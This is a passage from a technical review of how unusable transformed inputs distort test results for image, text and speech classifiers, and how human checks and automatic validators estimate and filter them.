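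Unusable inputs can even make the worse of two classifiers look better. If a transformation turns some digits into other digits, a classifier that reads the new digits correctly fails the test. Suppose classifier A fails on 2 per cent of usable inputs and 95 per cent of the changed digits, while classifier B fails on 4 and 60 per cent. With d = 8 per cent, A's apparent failure rate is 9.4 per cent and B's is 8.5 per cent, so B looks better. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024), whose tool *DiffGAN* searches for images on which two classifiers disagree, also warn that invalid inputs can skew such comparisons.

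A partial check helps a lot. If people find 60 of the 80 unusable inputs in the first example, D is 6 per cent and 20 remain among the other 940 inputs. Those 20 cause 14 of the 60 remaining violations, and the apparent failure rate falls to 6.4 per cent.

The tester can correct for the rest. If a is the apparent failure rate, the true rate is

p = (a − dq) / (1 − d).

With the first example's figures this gives (0.102 − 0.056) / 0.92, or 5 per cent. People can estimate d by checking a random sample of the test inputs. The tester can estimate q by running the classifier on the unusable inputs, which is a good reason to keep discarded inputs.

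### Checking only the failures

In the same example, only 8 per cent of all inputs are unusable, but people who looked only at the 102 violations would discard 55 per cent of them. A developer can use the 8 per cent to judge the transformation and the 55 per cent to estimate how many reported failures to ignore.

Many published figures cover only the inputs that made a classifier fail. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026), two assessors judged generated images that had changed a classifier's prediction. They accepted 11 of 25 handwritten digits, and a milder setting of the generator raised the accepted share to 80 per cent. The 56 per cent rejected at the first setting probably overstates the share of all images that setting spoils, because the images that left the prediction unchanged were likely clearer.

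Cho and colleagues checked 967 violations from their tests of language models and judged 62 per cent to be real faults. The other 38 per cent were false alarms, and bad transformations of the input were the most common cause. The researchers sampled three violations from each combination of model, task and relation, so a relation that rarely fails counts as much as one that fails often. The false-alarm rate among all violations could therefore be higher or lower than 38 per cent. *LLMORPH* (2026), a later paper on the same tool, gives false-alarm rates from 0 to 70 per cent, depending on the relation and the task. Rates in 15 earlier text studies ranged from 0 to 57 per cent.

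Running a test again does not remove such false alarms. Cho and colleagues ran each failed test ten times in total, since language models can answer the same question differently. Of the false alarms that came from bad inputs, 46 per cent failed all ten times, compared with 21 per cent of the real faults. A garbled question is equally garbled on every run, so consistent failure can be a sign of a bad input rather than a real fault.

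### Sampling error

People usually check a sample, and another sample would give a different ratio. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty. If D is the ratio in a sample of n inputs, the interval runs between

(D + z²/2n ± z√(D(1 − D)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. For 12 discarded inputs out of 200, D is 6 per cent and the interval runs from about 3.5 to 10.2 per cent.

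That range is wide enough to change how a tester interprets the results. If the tester used the sample only to estimate d and left the unusable inputs in, then with p = 5 per cent and q = 70 per cent, false alarms could make up 34 to 61 per cent of the violations.

Smaller samples are common. For the 11 valid digits out of 25, the interval for the valid share runs from 27 to 63 per cent. Even if people check 25 inputs and find none unusable, up to 13 per cent of the inputs could be unusable. To show that d is below the 0.8 per cent in the earlier example, people would have to check about 485 inputs and find none unusable.

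Adding judges does not make up for having few source inputs. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people classified photographs covered with geometric patterns, with 25 photographs at each level of difficulty. They averaged more than 93 per cent correct at every level, which is good evidence that even the strongest patterns left most photographs recognisable. But the 150 answers at each level concern only 25 photographs, so they reduce the error from careless judges more than the error from an unlucky choice of photographs. Making several versions of one source input has the same limitation, because a photograph that was already dark may become unusable in all of them.

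Two deletion ratios are comparable only if the source inputs are comparable. *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (2026) rewrote instructions for language models to imitate people who speak English as a second language, and in some tests added typos. The rewriting alone preserved the core content in 60.0 to 73.3 per cent of cases, depending on the setting. The researchers checked the text with typos on a different sample of instructions, so they warn that the difference between the two preservation rates does not measure the effect of the typos. They attribute the measured drop in performance to the whole transformation, including the loss of content, not to style alone.

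### Deleting too much

A strict check can make a classifier look better than it is. In the earlier example of 1,000 inputs, 80 are unusable and 920 are usable, with 46 real failures among the usable ones. A strict judge discards all 80, and also 100 photographs that are dark or blurred but still readable. These are the hardest of the usable photographs, and the classifier fails on 30 of them. That leaves 820 photographs with 16 failures, a rate of 2.0 per cent. The true rate is 5 per cent, so this result is too low, whereas the 10.2 per cent measured without any check is too high.

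Real inputs are sometimes dark and blurred too, and a driver who can just make out a pedestrian in fog expects the car to detect the pedestrian as well. A deletion ratio of 18 per cent could equally well come from an overly strict check or a harsh transformation. To find out whether the check is too strict, a tester can have a second group of people classify a sample of the discarded inputs. If most of them name the right class, it is.

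The bias is strongest when people check only failures, because every mistaken deletion then removes a failure and improves the score.

### HOMRS and its random transformations

Unsuitable transformations can easily produce apparent errors, as an experiment in *HOMRS* (Tambon, Antoniol and Khomh, 2021) shows. The paper presents a tool that chains up to three simple changes, such as a rotation followed by a blur, and searches for sets of up to five chains that expose many errors. The changes were mild, with rotations of at most 10 degrees and shifts of at most two pixels.

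The main score was the kill ratio, the share of source images for which at least one chain changes the prediction. This kind of score is especially sensitive to unusable inputs, because a changed prediction on one unusable version out of five is enough to count the image. If each version fails independently at the rates in the earlier example, the kill ratio is about 42 per cent, compared with 23 per cent if every version were usable.

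To exclude unsuitable chains, Tambon and colleagues measured how confident the network was. They ran it several times on each image, switching off different neurons at random each time, and averaged the outputs. They set a minimum confidence between the network's levels for ordinary images and for noise. If a chain fell below this minimum over the whole collection, they discarded its set, which removed entire transformations instead of single images.

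The comparison for handwritten digits used 30 random sets of chains. Three broke the limit, and these three had the highest kill ratios of the 30. A tester who picked the random set with the most "errors" would have picked one of them. On house numbers, no set broke the limit.

Transformations can have a high kill ratio without being faulty. The sets that HOMRS found by searching stayed within the limit and still averaged 76 per cent on the digits, compared with 21 per cent for the random sets. But the limit is based on the network's confidence, not on whether people can read the digits. It can let through a digit that has been changed into a different one, if the network confidently recognises the new digit. It can also exclude readable digits that confuse the network, which are the ones a tester wants to find.

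Filters that judge single images can be too strict as well. Tambon and colleagues tested a filter from an earlier tool on digits altered by an adversarial attack, which they regard as valid. The filter rejected more than 90 per cent of them, about the same share as for images that showed no digits.

### Invalid images in a CIFAR-10 benchmark

The effect of deletion on a well-known score became clear in 2024. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to resist adversarial attacks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They tested it with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, which could change each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255. The classifier correctly classified 73.71 per cent of the 10,000 attacked images, a record at the time.

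Three members of the research team and GPT-4 then classified the 2,629 images that the classifier had got wrong, and rated their confidence as high or low. People often guessed correctly even when unsure, so one correct answer was not always enough. The researchers accepted an image as valid if at least two of the four judges named the original class, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 invalid.

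The 727 invalid images make up 27.7 per cent of the failures but only 7.3 per cent of all 10,000 images. In 39 per cent of the invalid images, the classifier and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, for example because a horse now looked like another animal. The rest showed no clear object. Without the invalid images, the classifier's accuracy is 79.49 per cent (7,371 out of 9,273).

This figure is probably a little too high, because nobody checked the 7,371 images that the classifier got right. If 5 per cent of those were also invalid, accuracy after removing them as well would be 78.6 per cent. Some of the 727 may have been unclear before the attack, since the photographs are only 32 pixels wide and people made mistakes on the unaltered versions. AutoAttack tailors its changes to the classifier, so an image that it makes unreadable when attacking one classifier may stay readable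 when it attacks another.

The study also estimated people's average accuracy on the whole benchmark. If they classified all 7,371 other images correctly, it would be 90.46 per cent, so a classifier as accurate as a person would still appear to fail on almost one image in ten. On the valid images alone, the estimate rises to 96.46 per cent.

Later rankings have kept the original scoring, which includes the invalid images. In April 2026, RobustBench, a public ranking of classifiers under attack, still listed this classifier first, at 73.71 per cent. Deleting the invalid images adds 5.8 percentage points, more than twice the 2.6 points by which the classifier beat the previous record. A developer who compared a score without invalid images to the scores in the ranking could therefore claim a large advance without improving the classifier.

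## How many transformed inputs people judge unusable

Few researchers have checked transformed inputs as thoroughly as Bartoldson and colleagues checked their attacked photographs. Most studies in which people judged inputs used images from test input generators. Fewer used text, and very few used sound. The share of inputs that people reject ranges from 0.3 to 96 per cent, and much of that variation comes from which inputs the researchers showed and what they asked.

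### Five image generators

Riccio and Tonella ran five generators on three datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house-number digits cropped from street photographs) and ImageNet (photographs). Each generator had to produce 100 handwritten digits, 100 house numbers and 20 photographs that a classifier got wrong. To limit computation, the researchers used one class per dataset, so every handwritten digit and house number was supposed to show a 5 and every photograph a pizza.

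The generators work in different ways:

- DeepXplore brightens or darkens the image, covers part of it with a patch of random pixels, or changes the pixel values in random squares.
- DLFuzz adds faint noise.
- Sinvad and Feature Perturbations change numbers inside a generative network, which then produces a new image.
- DeepJanus redraws the outlines of digits, and the researchers found no way to apply it to photographs.

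The researchers recruited 220 assessors through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, and two of them judged each image. For a digit or house number, the assessor picked one of the ten digits or answered that the image showed none. For a photograph, the choices were pizza, the class the classifier had returned, another real object, or no real object. The researchers rejected answers from anyone who got an obvious test image wrong. They also left out every image that only one assessor found valid.

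In this table, the "kept label" columns count only valid images.

| Generator | Digits: valid (%) | Digits: kept label (%) | House numbers: valid (%) | House numbers: kept label (%) | Photographs: valid (%) | Photographs: kept label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81 | 92 | 77 | 79 | 90 | 94 |
| DLFuzz | 100 | 99 | 96 | 50 | 100 | 95 |
| Sinvad | 100 | 58 | 90 | 9 | 60 | 83 |
| Feature Perturbations | 99 | 54 | 81 | 46 | 100 | 100 |
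| DeepJanus | 100 | 93 | 61 | 9 | – | – |

The figures in the photograph columns are rough because they cover at most 20 images per generator. Sinvad's 60 per cent is based on only ten photographs, because the assessors disagreed about the other ten.

The results were worst for house numbers. On average, 81 per cent were valid, but only 38 per cent of the valid ones still showed a 5. People could read 90 per cent of Sinvad's house numbers, but nine out of ten of those showed another digit.

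The assessors agreed on whether 366 of the 500 house numbers were valid. They judged 296 valid, but only about 114 of those kept their label, so 69 per cent of the 366 were unusable. The same calculation gives 24 per cent for digits and 13 per cent for photographs. A tester who also discards the 134 house numbers on which the assessors disagreed would discard 77 per cent of the 500.

The generators may not be the main cause of some of the lost labels. DLFuzz's noise is too faint to turn a 5 into another digit, yet half of the valid house-number images it produced no longer counted as a 5. SVHN images are only 32 pixels wide and often include parts of neighbouring digits, so people may have misread some of the originals too. The study has no baseline of unaltered house numbers to check this against.

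The ratios also cover only images that a classifier got wrong, and a search for such images favours those whose correct label has changed. If a generator turns a 5 into a 3, a good classifier labels it 3, and the search wrongly counts this as an error. In an earlier study, which they cite, Riccio and Tonella found that images made to defeat a good classifier were more likely to be invalid than images made to defeat a poor one.

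None of the five generators uses blur or rotation, so their figures do not apply directly to those transformations. DeepXplore's light change is the closest to an ordinary transformation. It turned some digits almost completely white or black, because small steps can add up to a ruined image and the tool limits, at most, the size of each step. Brightening an image once by a fixed amount avoids this accumulation. DLFuzz's changes are barely visible, so its high shares of valid inputs are also a poor guide to the effects of strong noise.

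### Newer generators

*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) repeated this kind of check with three types of generative model, including diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise step by step. Two people judged each image, and 364 people took part in total.

1. Start from a code whose image the classifier gets right.
2. Make 25 variants of the code by adding small random numbers to it.
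3. Generate an image from each variant. Score it by the classifier's confidence in the expected class minus its highest confidence in any other class.
4. Stop if a score is below zero, because the classifier has now returned another class. Otherwise keep the lowest-scoring variants, recombine and alter them, and try again, for up to 250 rounds.

If the classifier is 70 per cent confident that an image shows a 5 and 20 per cent confident that it shows a 3, the score is 0.5. The score falls when the classifier starts to misread the 5, but also when the image really comes to look like a 3, so the search cannot use the score to separate classifier errors from changed digits.

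For the diffusion model, these are the numbers of failures that both assessors found valid and that kept their label:

| Task | Small steps | Large steps |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 6 of 44 (14%) | 12 of 87 (14%) |
| House numbers | 15 of 66 (23%) | 4 of 95 (4%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 29 of 78 (37%) | 37 of 87 (43%) |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 39 of 86 (45%) | 46 of 87 (53%) |
| ImageNet, pizza | 65 of 71 (92%) | 63 of 73 (86%) |

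Images that divided the assessors count as unusable here, so the shares are lower than they would be under Riccio and Tonella's method.

With large steps, 86 per cent of the pizza images were usable but only 53 per cent of the teddy bear images, although the classifier and the type of generator were the same. Riccio and Tonella's figures for pizza and the digit 5 may therefore not hold for other classes.

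The large steps were ten times the size of the small ones, and the paper found no clear evidence that they made images less usable overall, though the house numbers are an obvious exception. The search stops at the first failure, which came much sooner with large steps. For house numbers, it came after 13 rounds on average instead of 131. The final images may therefore be no further from their starting points than those made with small steps. A tester who raises the strength of blur or noise has no such stopping point, so this result is no reason to expect strong settings to keep images usable.

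### Photographs redrawn from captions

*DILLEMA* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that alters photographs by rewriting their captions. One model captions the photograph, for example "A yellow bird on a twig". A language model then identifies details that can change without affecting the class and rewrites the caption, for example making the bird blue. Finally, a diffusion model generates an image from the new caption, following the edges in the original photograph to keep the bird's shape and position.

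Five people judged each image, and the researchers used only the images on which at least four agreed. In a random sample of 300 redrawn ImageNet photographs, 299 kept their label. The researchers also showed people 100 redrawn photographs that ResNet-18 had misclassified, and people judged only 82.7 per cent of these valid.

Testers act on failures, so the lower figure matters more to them. It means about one reported failure in six is a false alarm, and a developer who investigates or trains on it will be correcting something that was not wrong. The figure of 299 out of 300 applies to all the tool's images, including those the classifier got right, which nobody needs to investigate.

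However, the two results are hard to reconcile. ResNet-18 misclassified 53.29 per cent of the redrawn photographs, so about 160 of the 300 randomly chosen ones should have been failures. If 17.3 per cent of failures were invalid, that sample should have contained about 28 invalid images, but people found only one. The gap is too large to be due to chance. The paper mentions two types of question, so people may have judged the two samples by different standards.

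Baresi and colleagues use the lower figure, 82.7 per cent, to correct their test results. The three networks they tested misclassified an average of 47.0 per cent of the redrawn photographs, and multiplying by 0.827 reduces this to 38.9 per cent. But the 82.7 per cent comes from ResNet-18, the least accurate of the three, and the share of false alarms could be larger for the other two.

The researchers also redrew 10,000 road scenes for a system that labels every pixel as road, vehicle, pedestrian and so on, and showed people a random sample of 100. People agreed that the road remained in 98.9 per cent of the scenes, and that vehicles remained in all 24 scenes where there was a clear verdict on them. Pedestrians remained in 11 of 13 scenes, which gives a 95 per cent interval of 58 to 96 per cent.

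### Images on which two classifiers disagree

Aghababaeyan and colleagues compared images from DiffGAN, which uses a generative network to find such disagreements, with images from DRfuzz, which applies a series of changes to existing images and is therefore closer to an ordinary transformation. Three experts labelled each image valid or invalid without knowing which tool had made it. They had to reject digits that were blank, incomplete or a blend of two, and the majority decided each label.

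The tools produced far too many images to check, so the experts judged random samples of 364 to 384. The researchers then used bootstrapping to estimate how much the valid share would vary from sample to sample:

1. Draw images at random from the labelled sample until there are as many as in the original. The same image may come up more than once.
2. Compute the valid share.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times.
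4. Take the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the results.

| Images | Classifier pair | DiffGAN: valid (%) | DRfuzz: valid (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1 | 91.3 (88.2 to 94.0) | 82.5 (78.5 to 86.4) |
| Digits | 2 | 80.0 (76.0 to 83.3) | 79.0 (75.8 to 82.0) |
| Digits | 3 | 89.7 (86.9 to 92.7) | 80.9 (76.9 to 84.9) |
| Digits | 4 | 81.1 (77.2 to 84.8) | 74.7 (70.4 to 79.1) |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 78.0 (73.5 to 82.0) | 67.0 (62.0 to 71.1) |
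| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 71.0 (66.2 to 75.3) | 58.0 (52.9 to 62.9) |

The experts rejected 18 to 25 per cent of DRfuzz's digits and 33 to 42 per cent of its CIFAR-10 images. DiffGAN did better in every row, but for the second pair of digit classifiers the intervals overlap almost completely. The paper also gives a p-value of 0.000001 for the difference between the tools on digits, calculated from 4,000 bootstrap results per tool. Drawing more bootstrap results can make this p-value arbitrarily small, so the intervals are better evidence.

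The experts did not check whether an image had kept its original class, because this kind of test does not require it. If a 5 has become a clear 3, both classifiers should label it "3", and a disagreement still proves that at least one is wrong.

The same paper reports another check of the two tools, with very different results. For a later experiment, a labelling company marked 1,200 digits per tool and classifier pair, taken from shorter runs, as 0 to 9 or invalid. It rejected 3 to 34 of DiffGAN's images (at most 2.8 per cent), whereas the experts had rejected 9 to 20 per cent. It rejected 21 to 121 of DRfuzz's images (at most 10.1 per cent). The wording of the task probably explains much of the gap, because the experts had instructions to reject blends, while someone who has to name a digit may settle for the most likely one.

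### Texts that changed a classifier's answer

For text, Huang, He and colleagues (2022), in *AEON*, collected human ratings of texts edited by four testing methods. They applied each method to 400 texts from each of five datasets. The classifiers had to judge the sentiment of a review, whether one sentence follows from another, or whether two questions mean the same thing. Of the 8,000 edited texts, 3,262 made a classifier fail.

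The researchers drew 100 of these failures from each dataset and had three native English speakers with university degrees rate each one. The raters scored consistency (how closely the edited text kept the original's meaning) and naturalness, both from 1 to 5, and then did the classifier's task themselves. If their majority answer differed from the original label, the failure counted as a false alarm.

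| Measure | Result for the 500 texts |
|---|---|
| Mean consistency | 2.627 out of 5 |
| Mean naturalness | 2.916 out of 5 |
| Meaning changed | 71% |
| Unnatural | 57% |
| False alarm | 44% |
| Natural, with the meaning intact | 15% |

In one false alarm, the editing software had turned "a frustrating patchwork" into "a sparkling patchwork", which reverses the sentiment.

If the false-alarm rate of 44 per cent holds for all 3,262 failures, about 1,435 were false alarms and 1,827 were real errors. The paper gives 1,435 as the number of real errors, which appears to be a mistake.

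The deletion ratio for these 500 texts depends on what a tester requires. It is 44 per cent if the class must stay the same, 71 per cent if the meaning must stay the same, and 85 per cent if the text must also sound natural. At least 27 per cent of the texts changed their meaning but kept their class. Huang and colleagues give the example of a text changed to say that a person enjoyed a film at the cinema instead of at home, which leaves its sentiment the same.

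Three of the four methods come from research on adversarial attacks and search for words that make the classifier fail. The fourth is CheckList, which here made simple edits such as contractions and name changes. The paper gives only a combined false-alarm rate of 44 per cent for the four methods, so the rate for CheckList's edits may be far lower.

### Violations by language models

The check by Cho and colleagues, in which 62 per cent of 967 violations were real faults, was less thorough in one respect. The three researchers divided the violations among themselves, so only one person judged each. A web page highlighted the differences between the two inputs and between the two outputs, and the researcher chose one of seven labels for the cause. (The paper's introduction gives slightly different figures, 937 violations and about 60 per cent.)

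Faulty transformations, the most common cause of false alarms, changed the text either too much or, where the relation expected a different answer, too little. Most of the other false alarms arose when software compared the outputs:

- In question answering, 31 per cent of the false alarms came from a failure to recognise that "unknown" and a similar reply meant the same.
- In a task about how two people or things are related, 24 per cent came from answers that differed but were both correct. Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I.

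These mistakes cannot occur with a classifier that returns one of a few fixed classes. The share of violations that came from bad inputs alone is therefore lower than the overall false-alarm rate of 38 per cent.

Cho and colleagues also noticed that the models sometimes answered badly garbled questions surprisingly well, and they suspect that the models were trained on the datasets. If a model has memorized the answer, it can get a question right that no person could, and nobody then counts that question as unusable.

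### Listening tests

The evidence for sound is thin. The best of it is the emotion study by Jaiswal and Mower Provost. Besides changes in pitch and speed, their listeners judged recordings with added sounds that people make while talking:

| Sound added | Change in perceived activation (%) | Change in perceived valence (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Short filler, such as "uh" | 6 | 3 |
| Filler with long pauses around it | 10 | 6 |
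| Laughter | 16 | 17 |
| Crying | 20 | 22 |

The listeners were native English speakers in the United States, and they agreed in 79 per cent of cases. The speaker's gender, the original emotion and the length of the recording had no significant effect on whether the perceived emotion changed. Room echo and gradual changes in loudness rarely altered the perceived emotion. *Implicit Design Choices and Their Impact on Emotion Recognition Model Development* uses such results to separate changes that may alter it from those that do not, which gives testers a list of safer transformations for this task.

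This study covers altered recordings in general, not just those a classifier got wrong. A recording that sounds different can still be usable, because the classifier in the study distinguishes only three levels of activation, and a voice can sound slightly calmer and stay at the same level. The share of recordings with a wrong label may therefore be lower than the share that sounded different.

Tests of whether people can still make out the words provide even less evidence of how often alterations make speech unusable. About 31 per cent of the failures that *ASTER* reported were false alarms, but this rate depends on the tool's threshold for reporting a failure, a cosine similarity below 0.8 between the recogniser's output and the original text. Wang and colleagues published only average ratings of their altered clips, and Du and colleagues didn't count unrecognisable recordings. A tester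 who wants to know how many words people can still make out after a given low-pass filter or at a given noise level has to run a new listening test.

### Comparing the studies

| Study | What people judged | Grounds for rejection | Rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riccio and Tonella | images that a classifier got wrong | unrecognisable, or class changed | digits 24, house numbers 69, photographs 13 |
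| *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, diffusion model | images that a classifier got wrong | unrecognisable, class changed, or assessors disagreed | 8 to 96 |
| Baresi and colleagues | random sample of redrawn photographs | class changed | 0.3 |
| Baresi and colleagues | redrawn photographs that ResNet-18 got wrong | invalid | 17.3 |
| Aghababaeyan and colleagues, DRfuzz | images on which two classifiers disagreed | unrecognisable | 18 to 42 |
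| Huang and colleagues | texts that a classifier got wrong | class changed | 44 |
| Cho and colleagues | violations by language models | false alarm from any cause | 38 |
| Moradi and Samwald | edited texts, whatever the classifier's answer | meaningless | 4 to 57 |
| Jaiswal and Mower Provost | altered recordings, whatever the classifier's answer | emotion changed, for pitch, speed and added vocal sounds | 6 to 29 |
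| *ASTER* | reported failures of a speech recogniser | false alarm | 31 |

The emotion study covered recordings regardless of the classifier's answer, while most of the image studies covered only failures, where unusable inputs are more common, especially if the classifier is good. The table therefore doesn't show that sound survives transformation better than text or images.

The studies also reject inputs on different grounds. Depending on the grounds used, the table could list 44, 71 or 85 per cent for Huang and colleagues' 500 texts, and 69 or 77 per cent for the house numbers. The researchers did not match the strength of the changes either. Recolouring a bird is a milder change than removing four words, and no common scale exists for comparing the two.

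Comparisons within one study are safer, because the same kind of judges answered the same question. Listeners heard a different emotion more often after a drop in pitch than after a short "uh", and testers can rely on that order more than on either percentage. The table has no figures for blur or rotation at a given severity level, so testers have to check a sample of their own images.

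## Automatic filters for unusable inputs

Checking by eye and ear is slow, and a single test run can produce thousands of transformed inputs. A validator scores each input and discards it if the score falls on the wrong side of a cut-off. Some scores measure similarity to the source, while others measure similarity to the training data or the fluency of a sentence. None directly measures whether a person would name the right class, so testers also have to compare the validator's decisions with people's judgments.

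### Comparing an image with its source

Ben Braiek and Khomh filter the images in DeepEvolution by structural similarity. Software slides a small window over both images, computes an index at each position and averages the results. In one window the index is

(2mm′ + c₁) / (m² + m′² + c₁) × (2k + c₂) / (v + v′ + c₂),

where m and m′ are the mean pixel values before and after the transformation, v and v′ are the variances, k is the covariance, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants (about 6.5 and 58.5 for pixel values up to 255). An unchanged window scores 1.

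The first fraction depends on brightness and the second on contrast and pattern. Raising the mean brightness from 100 to 140 without clipping lowers the index only to 0.95. In a window with a variance of 2,500, fog that shrinks the differences between pixels to a tenth of their size lowers the second fraction to 0.22. Ben Braiek and Khomh reject images whose index falls below a tuned cut-off, because a very low index means the image has lost nearly all the information in its source.

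The index compares pixels in the same position, which makes it unreliable for geometric changes. If a picture shows black and white stripes one pixel wide, shifting it sideways by one pixel swaps black and white at every position. The index falls to almost −1, though the stripes look the same.

### Reconstructing the image

A variational autoencoder consists of two neural networks trained together. The encoder compresses an image into a short code, and the decoder rebuilds the image from the code. Because the code is much shorter than the image, the networks can only reproduce patterns that were common in the training images, so they usually rebuild unfamiliar images with larger errors.

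Riccio and Tonella tested two validators of this kind, SelfOracle and DAIV. Both train the autoencoder on the same images as the classifier, but they set the cut-off differently. SelfOracle needs only ordinary images:

1. Measure the reconstruction error of each training image.
2. Fit a gamma distribution, a smooth curve with a long right tail, to these errors.
3. Choose the share of ordinary images that the filter may wrongly reject, for example 1 per cent.
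4. Put the cut-off where that share of the curve lies to its right.

Riccio and Tonella chose 0.01 per cent, or one ordinary image in 10,000.

DAIV also needs a set of foreign images that certainly don't belong to the task. For handwritten digits these were pictures of clothing, for house numbers CIFAR-10 photographs, and for ImageNet the faces of celebrities. DAIV's decoder returns a mean and a spread for each pixel, from which the software computes a fidelity score that is higher for better reconstructions. It then tries many cut-offs and keeps the one with the highest F-measure,

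F = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of accepted images that are ordinary and R is the share of ordinary images that the filter accepts. Suppose there are 100 digits and 100 pictures of clothing. A cut-off that accepts 95 digits and 5 pictures of clothing has an F-measure of 0.95. A stricter one that accepts 80 digits and no clothing scores 0.89, so DAIV keeps the first. A ruined digit may look much more like a digit than a shirt does, though, so a cut-off that separates digits from shirts can still let it through.

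### Densities and distances

*Enhancing Valid Test Input Generation with Distribution Awareness for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Keung and colleagues, 2024) compares DAIV with three other validators. PixelCNN++ estimates the probability of each pixel value from the pixels before it, and rejects images whose combined probability is too low. The other two use features, which are numbers that the later layers of a trained network compute from an image. DeepKNN measures the distance from an image's features to those of its 50th nearest training image (the 100th for road scenes). DeepSVDD trains a network to place the features of ordinary images close to a central point, and rejects any image whose features fall outside a sphere around that point.

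Kernel Inception Distance uses features to compare two whole sets of images, for example 1,000 photographs before and after blurring. An image network called Inception computes 2,048 features for each image, and the similarity of two images with features **a** and **b** is

k(**a**, **b**) = (**a**·**b** / 2048 + 1)³.

The distance is the average similarity between pairs of source images, plus the average between pairs of transformed images, minus twice the average between a source image and a transformed one. It is close to 0 if the network represents the two sets similarly, and it grows as the representations become less similar. A tester can use it to drop a severity level, but not to identify individual images to discard. If blur ruins four photographs in a hundred, the distance may hardly change.

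### Scores for meaning and fluency

BERTScore compares two texts token by token. BERT first computes a vector for each token, taking the surrounding words into account. BERTScore then finds the most similar source token for each token of the transformed text, using cosine similarity, and averages these similarities. It does the same in the other direction and takes the harmonic mean of the two averages (the F-measure).

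This makes small edits look harmless, even when they reverse the meaning. According to Huang and colleagues, BERT's vectors for "accept" and "reject" have a cosine similarity of 0.846. Replacing one with the other in a ten-token sentence still gives a score of about 0.985 if the other nine tokens match perfectly. Matching can also hide an added negation. If the original sentence already contains "not", a second "not" added elsewhere closely matches the first.

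AEON, the filter that Huang and colleagues built, gives separate scores for meaning and naturalness. For meaning, it works as follows.

1. Use the Levenshtein distance, applied to tokens, to find the places where the texts differ.
2. Cut out a patch of five tokens around each place, in both texts.
3. Compute the cosine similarity of each pair of patches, and of the two whole texts.
4. Add 0.1 times the lowest patch similarity, 0.2 times the average patch similarity and 0.7 times the whole-text similarity.

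Suppose one word has changed, and the similarity is 0.4 between the patches and 0.95 between the whole texts. The combined score is 0.785, which is below AEON's cut-off of 0.87 for sentiment, although the whole-text similarity alone would have passed. The patch also supplies context, which matters because "charged" and "indicted" are synonyms in a courtroom but not in a question about charging a phone.

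To score naturalness, AEON hides each token in turn and uses BERT to estimate the probability of that token from the rest of the text. The score is 0.6 times the lowest probability plus 0.4 times the average, and the cut-off is 0.21. In one positive film review, a testing tool replaced "powerful" with "terrible". The altered text reads smoothly and passed the naturalness check with 0.22, but AEON rejected it because its meaning score was 0.58.

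AEON's meaning scores matched human ratings better than BERTScore did. Given one text that people found consistent with its source and one that they did not, AEON ranked the first higher about 74 per cent of the time, compared with about 58 per cent for BERTScore and 50 per cent for guessing. AEON's naturalness score reached only 63 per cent. Of the failures that AEON accepted, 26.2 per cent were false alarms, compared with 44 per cent before filtering. The researchers seem to have chosen the cut-offs using the same 500 rated texts, so the filter may do somewhat worse on new ones.

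### Agreement among several systems

A tester with several systems for the same task can use them to check each other. To test speech recognisers, *ASDF* (Yuen, Pang and colleagues, 2023) takes sentences that a recogniser got wrong, changes them, for example by altering the tense, and converts the new versions to audio with text-to-speech. It discards a new sentence if none of the recognisers transcribes it correctly. Otherwise, it counts an error for each recogniser that got the sentence wrong.

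The rule is easy to apply, and a correct transcript is strong evidence that the sentence is intelligible, because a recogniser is unlikely to get a whole sentence right by chance. But the rule also discards any clear sentence that every recogniser gets wrong. Suppose each of three recognisers fails on 20 per cent of clear sentences. If their failures are independent, all three fail together on 0.8 per cent, and the rule discards little. If they always fail on the same sentences, the rule discards the whole 20 per cent and the test finds no errors. Yuen and colleagues don't check the discarded sentences with human listeners, so the size of this loss is unknown.

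The rule works much less well for classifiers with few classes. If three two-class sentiment classifiers guess at random on a garbled review, at least one will return the original label seven times out of eight, and the review will stay in the test.

### Language models as judges

A tester can also show the input to a general language model and ask whether it is valid. *DEEPNAQQAL* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) tested this on images with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 and the openly available LLaVA. One instruction defined a valid input for the task, such as a handwritten digit, and a second asked for a verdict on the attached image. The software then reduced the reply to "valid" or "invalid". The prompts included no worked examples, because in early trials the models repeated the examples' verdicts regardless of the image.

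The model judges tended to reject images with unusual backgrounds. GPT-5.1 rejected almost three quarters of DLFuzz's faintly noisy digits, all of which people had found valid. GPT-5.1 dates from 2025, and newer models may do better. As with human judges, asking the model which digit it sees, instead of whether the image is valid, would also catch images whose class has changed.

### How often the filters agree with people

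Riccio and Tonella compared DAIV and SelfOracle with their human assessors and found that the filters agreed with the assessors in 78 per cent of cases. DAIV averaged 75 per cent and SelfOracle 82. Because most of the images were valid, a filter that accepted every image would have done better, agreeing with the assessors 88 per cent of the time, averaged in the same way.

It is more useful to count the two kinds of error separately. The paper's figures for the 914 images on which both assessors agreed add up as follows:

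| Filter | Invalid images rejected | Valid images rejected | Invalid share of the accepted images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 95 | 0 of 819 | 10.4 |
| DAIV | 40 of 95 | 216 of 819 | 8.4 |
| SelfOracle | 29 of 95 | 107 of 819 | 8.5 |

Both filters threw away several times as many good images as bad ones, and the share of invalid images hardly fell.

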